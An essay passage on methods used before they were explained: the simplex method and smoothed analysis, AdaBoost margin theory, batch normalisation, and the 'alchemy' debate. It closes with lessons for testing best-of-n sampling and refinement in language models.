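These three cases make unexplained methods look better than they are, because people mostly remember the ones that turned out to be right. *The Conquest of Scurvy* (Lloyd, 1963) recounts that John Woodall, a surgeon with the East India Company, wrote in 1617 that lemon juice should have "the first place" among remedies for scurvy. But *Ancient Methods of Treatment* (1906) shows that Woodall also recommended enemas and bloodletting. He could not explain any of these treatments, and historians now celebrate only the lemon juice.

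We therefore cannot use a list of famous successes to estimate how likely an unexplained method is to work. For that, historians would have to list all the remedies doctors used at a certain time and count how many later passed a fair test. Lind's trial is a very small count of this kind, and only one of its six treatments produced a rapid cure.

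## How were algorithms explained after they were already in use?

Computer scientists have also relied on algorithms that nobody could fully explain, including the simplex method, AdaBoost and batch normalisation. All three became standard tools, and researchers later had to revise or replace an early explanation of each.

### The simplex method

Linear programming means making a quantity such as profit as large as possible while respecting limits on things like labour and materials. With d variables and n constraints, the problem is

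maximise c · x, subject to A x ≤ b

where x is the list of values to choose, and A, b and c hold the data. The allowed values of x form a solid with flat faces, and normally one of its corners is a best solution. George Dantzig devised the simplex method in 1947. It starts at one corner and keeps moving along an edge to a better one until no neighbouring corner is better. If several edges lead upwards, a pivot rule chooses between them.

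*Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method* (Bach and Huiberts, 2025) dates the simplex method's first use to early 1948 and notes that, in practice, the number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. This is surprising because the number of corners of the feasible region can grow exponentially.

In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty found problems on which the method is extremely slow. Their example is a slightly squashed cube:

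0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1, and ε × (previous variable) ≤ each later variable ≤ 1 − ε × (previous variable)

Here ε is between 0 and 1/2, and the aim is to maximise the last variable. With three variables and ε = 1/4, the cube has eight corners, where x₃ is 0, 1/16, 3/16, 1/4, 3/4, 13/16, 15/16 and 1. Each corner shares an edge with the next, so the method can climb through all eight, although the best corner also shares an edge with the first. With 50 variables, a path like this has more than 10^15 steps. Researchers later found similar examples for almost every major pivot rule.

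Klee and Minty's theorem describes the worst case, but the simplex method does much better on real problems. In the 1970s and 1980s, other researchers studied the average case. They proved that on various kinds of random problem, the expected number of steps is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. But real problems have a structure that random ones lack, so these proofs did not explain why the method works well in practice.

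Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, combined the two approaches:

smoothed cost = maximum over all inputs of (average cost after adding random noise to the input)

In smoothed analysis, an opponent picks the worst problem, and then Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ changes every number in A and b. This is worst-case analysis when σ is zero, and it approaches average-case analysis as σ grows. Spielman and Teng proved that with this noise, a version of the simplex method has an expected running time polynomial in the problem's size and 1/σ.

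Klee and Minty showed that the simplex method is slow on some inputs. Spielman and Teng later showed that their version of the method is fast on average when any input, even a slow one, is changed slightly at random.

The original bound on the number of steps was proportional to d^55 × n^86 × σ^−30. For d = 10 variables and n = 20 constraints, the first two factors come to about 10^167, although such a problem has at most 184,756 corners. The theorem therefore explained why the number of steps does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem, but the bound was too loose to predict how many steps a particular problem takes. Bach and Huiberts reduced it to about σ^(−1/2) × d^(11/4) × (log n)^(7/4) and proved that the power of σ is essentially the best possible. Reducing the noise σ to a hundredth of its size now raises the bound by a factor of 10 instead of 10^60.

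### Does smoothed analysis describe real software?

Both of these researchers also co-wrote *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (Bach, Black and colleagues, 2025), a detailed criticism of smoothed analysis. It argues, for three reasons, that the noise is a poor model of real data.

- In most practical problems, fewer than 0.1% of the entries in A are non-zero, but the noise makes all of them non-zero. If the noise affects only the non-zero entries, Klee and Minty's cube stays exponentially slow under a well-known pivot rule.
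- Solver manuals tell users to enter data as precisely as possible, because rounding can slow the software down. The smoothed bound gets better with more noise.
- The numbers in a real problem often depend on each other. In a test problem called PILOT4, independent random changes of just 0.1% to one constraint made the original solution violate it by 150% on average.

Researchers studying the simplex method propose to start from the software that implements it, an approach they call by-the-book analysis. They read the source code of two open-source solvers, studied the manuals of two commercial ones and interviewed developers. They report that every major simplex solver deliberately adds small random amounts to its constraint limits. These amounts are similar in size to the errors the solver tolerates, usually about 10^−6. Developers knew that this made solvers faster, but had no theory of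 why.

Bach and colleagues prove that with such perturbations, the expected number of steps is polynomial if the problem is reasonably scaled. The perturbations leave the matrix A unchanged, so the result also covers problems where most entries of A are zero. Quadrupling the perturbation roughly halves the bound, which fits the developers' experience that larger perturbations work better. In this explanation, the helpful noise comes from the algorithm rather than the data, although textbook descriptions of the algorithm usually omit it.

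The new theory is still a simplification. It assumes exact arithmetic and uses a pivot rule that makes the mathematics manageable. Its bound on the number of steps grows at least as fast as d^1.5, while the number of steps in practice grows roughly linearly.

### AdaBoost and the margin

AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, combines many simple classifiers, such as small decision trees, into one accurate classifier.

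1. Give all training examples equal weight.
2. Train a simple classifier on the weighted examples.
3. Give this classifier a vote, which is larger if it makes fewer weighted errors.
4. Increase the weights of the examples it got wrong, reduce the others and go back to step 2.

The final classifier takes a weighted vote and becomes more complex with every round. Standard theory therefore suggested that it would eventually overfit, learning accidental details of the training data and doing worse on new examples. But in early experiments, the error on new examples often kept falling after the training error had reached zero.

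In 1998, Schapire, Freund and colleagues explained this by how decisive the vote is. Suppose that each simple classifier answers +1 or −1, that the votes add up to 1 and that the correct label is also +1 or −1. The margin of an example is

margin = correct label × weighted sum of the answers

If classifiers with 80% of the vote are right, the margin is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Any positive margin gives the right answer. As *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) notes, AdaBoost continues to improve the margins after it has classified every training example correctly. With m training examples and |H| possible simple classifiers, the 1998 theory guarantees with high probability that, up to constants,

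error on new examples ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + √( ln m × ln|H| / (m × θ²) )

for any threshold θ above zero. The number of rounds does not appear in this bound, so extra rounds can improve the guarantee if they increase the margins.

Leo Breiman tested this explanation. He proved a sharper bound that uses only the smallest margin in the training data. For m training examples, this bound shrinks in proportion to (ln m)/m, while the older one shrinks in proportion to the square root of that quantity. With 10,000 examples, the two values are about 0.0009 and 0.03. He then designed arc-gv, an algorithm that directly maximises the smallest margin. *Feature Learning Viewpoint of AdaBoost and a New Algorithm* (2019) recounts that arc-gv consistently achieved larger minimum margins than AdaBoost but made more errors on new examples. Breiman concluded that the margin theory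 was in serious doubt.

Reyzin and Schapire (2006), in *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, reproduced Breiman's result and found a flaw in the comparison. Breiman had tried to keep the trees equally complex by giving them all the same number of leaves, but the trees in arc-gv were much deeper. A binary tree with 16 leaves can have a depth anywhere from 4 to 15. Deeper trees are more complex, which corresponds to a larger |H| in the bound. Breiman's experiment had therefore changed both the margins and the complexity of the trees.

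Reyzin and Schapire also repeated the comparison with decision stumps, trees with only one split, which all have the same depth. According to *Analysis of boosting algorithms using the smooth margin function* (2008), arc-gv still had larger minimum margins with complexity controlled, but AdaBoost had much higher margins overall and generally did better on new examples.

This fits the 1998 bound, which does not depend only on the smallest margin. Suppose one classifier has a margin of 0.1 on every example, and another has a margin of 0.05 on 1% of examples and 0.5 on the rest. The first has the larger minimum margin, but it needs θ just below 0.1 to keep the first term at zero, while the second can use θ = 0.4. The first term then adds one percentage point to the second classifier's bound, but its square-root term is only about a quarter as large.

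Theorists kept the original idea but had to work out which feature of the margins matters. In 2011, Wang, Sugiyama and colleagues proved a sharper bound than Breiman's, using a different margin. They suggested that the minimum margin may not be crucial. Work on the bounds continued at least until 2025, when *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* appeared, 27 years after the first explanation.

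### Batch normalisation

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a step that rescales the values inside a neural network. For each small batch of training examples, it changes every value in a layer to

γ × (value − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation) + β

where γ and β are numbers that the network learns. On an image classification task, a network with this step reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

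Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement from batch normalisation to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". Each layer receives its inputs from earlier layers, which change during training, so it must keep adapting. Normalisation fixes the mean and spread of these inputs, which should make learning easier. This explanation became widely accepted, although Lipton and Steinhardt objected that nobody had rigorously shown that reducing the shift caused the improvement.

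Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested whether batch normalisation helps by keeping each layer's inputs stable. They added random noise after each normalisation step and changed the noise's mean and spread throughout training. This made the inputs to each layer less stable than in a plain network without normalisation, yet the noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised one and much better than the plain one. The same noise stopped the plain network from training at all. Unstable inputs can therefore do harm, but preventing them does not seem to be how batch normalisation helps.

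They also measured the shift by how much each layer's gradient changed when the earlier layers were updated. Normalised networks often had more of this shift than plain ones. A 25-layer network without the usual non-linear functions had almost no shift to begin with, but normalisation still improved its training greatly. If the original explanation were right, normalisation should have helped little there.

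Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays accurate over longer steps. They proved that for a single layer, the loss gradient with respect to the layer's outputs is at most γ/σ times as long as in the plain network, where γ is the learned scale factor and σ is the batch standard deviation. With γ = 1 and σ = 2, it is at most half as long. Other ways of rescaling layer outputs helped training about as much, even though they left the input distributions less stable than in the plain network.

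The explanation that batch normalisation smooths the loss also has critics. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the sharpness of the loss, its greatest curvature at the current weights. For step size η, the standard convergence proof for gradient descent requires the sharpness to stay below 2/η. In their experiments, it rose to about 2/η and stayed there, with or without batch normalisation. At the same step size, normalisation therefore did not make the loss smoother along the training path, but the normalised network still trained faster.

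In one comparison, Santurkar and colleagues measured smoothness over a distance 30 times the actual training step. When Cohen and colleagues used the actual step, the difference disappeared. They accept that the result at the longer distance may explain why normalised networks can use larger steps. They also do not rule out a smoothing effect in ordinary training, which uses small batches, because their experiments used all the training data in every step. The finding also shows that the convergence proof does not fully explain gradient descent on neural networks, let alone refinement with written feedback.

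Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, gave a counterexample to another part of the theory, a lemma by Santurkar and colleagues which implied that batch normalisation brings a network's starting weights closer to the best ones. The counterexample is a single neuron with three training examples that already starts at its best weights. The lemma would require these weights to still be optimal after normalisation, but they are not. This disproves the lemma as a general claim, but it does not show that normalisation never improves the starting point, although the paper's title suggests this.

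*Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) attributes the benefit of batch normalization to separating the length of a layer's weights from their direction, so that training can adjust each separately. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) concludes that internal covariate shift does not seem to be a valid explanation, but adds that machine learning papers make thousands of similarly vague claims every year.

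### The alchemy debate

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht received a test-of-time award for a paper at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In his acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Alchemists made real discoveries but could not explain why their methods worked. Rahimi and Recht complained that machine learning had come to rely on tricks that nobody properly understood, including batch normalisation.

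Yann LeCun of Facebook replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that Rahimi's comparison of machine learning to alchemy was insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is valuable, but said that inventing new methods is also important. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before a theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics and aeroplanes before aerodynamics. He compared using only well-understood methods to searching for lost car keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

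LeCun is right that waiting for a theory can mean losing useful methods. If engineers had rejected the simplex method in 1972 because of Klee and Minty's theorem, they would have given up something that still works well today. But his "almost always" is too strong. According to an essay in Quanta Magazine (2021), knowledge often flows from practice to theory, but it flowed the other way in satellite navigation, which would drift by about 7 miles a day without general relativity.

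His reply also leaves part of the complaint unanswered, because people can use a method before they understand it without accepting an untested explanation of it. Ioffe and Szegedy were right to publish batch normalisation as soon as it worked, but the field could have run the noise experiment in 2015 instead of 2018. Recht himself later said there was room for both methodical and adventurous research.

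### Applying these lessons to best-of-n and refinement

The simplex method shows that a worst-case proof may reveal little about ordinary use. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-n can be suboptimal also relies on specially constructed cases, so we cannot infer from it how often real prompts resemble those cases. A smoothed analysis could test whether regret stays high in these cases after small random changes to the scores and the base model's probabilities. Sriraman and Block took another approach and measured win rate instead of average reward.

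Both Breiman and Santurkar et al. learned more by changing the supposed cause than they could have by observing that it usually accompanied success. But the dispute over arc-gv shows that such an experiment is reliable only if nothing else changes. In a test of refinement with mismatched feedback, the real and mismatched comments should be equally long and detailed. Otherwise, a difference in the answers might come from the amount of advice rather than from whether it fits the answer.

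It also helps to test an explanation on cases where it predicts no benefit, such as the network with almost no covariate shift. Researchers could likewise test whether a model's judgement explains the gains from unaided revision by using questions where that judgement is no better than chance.
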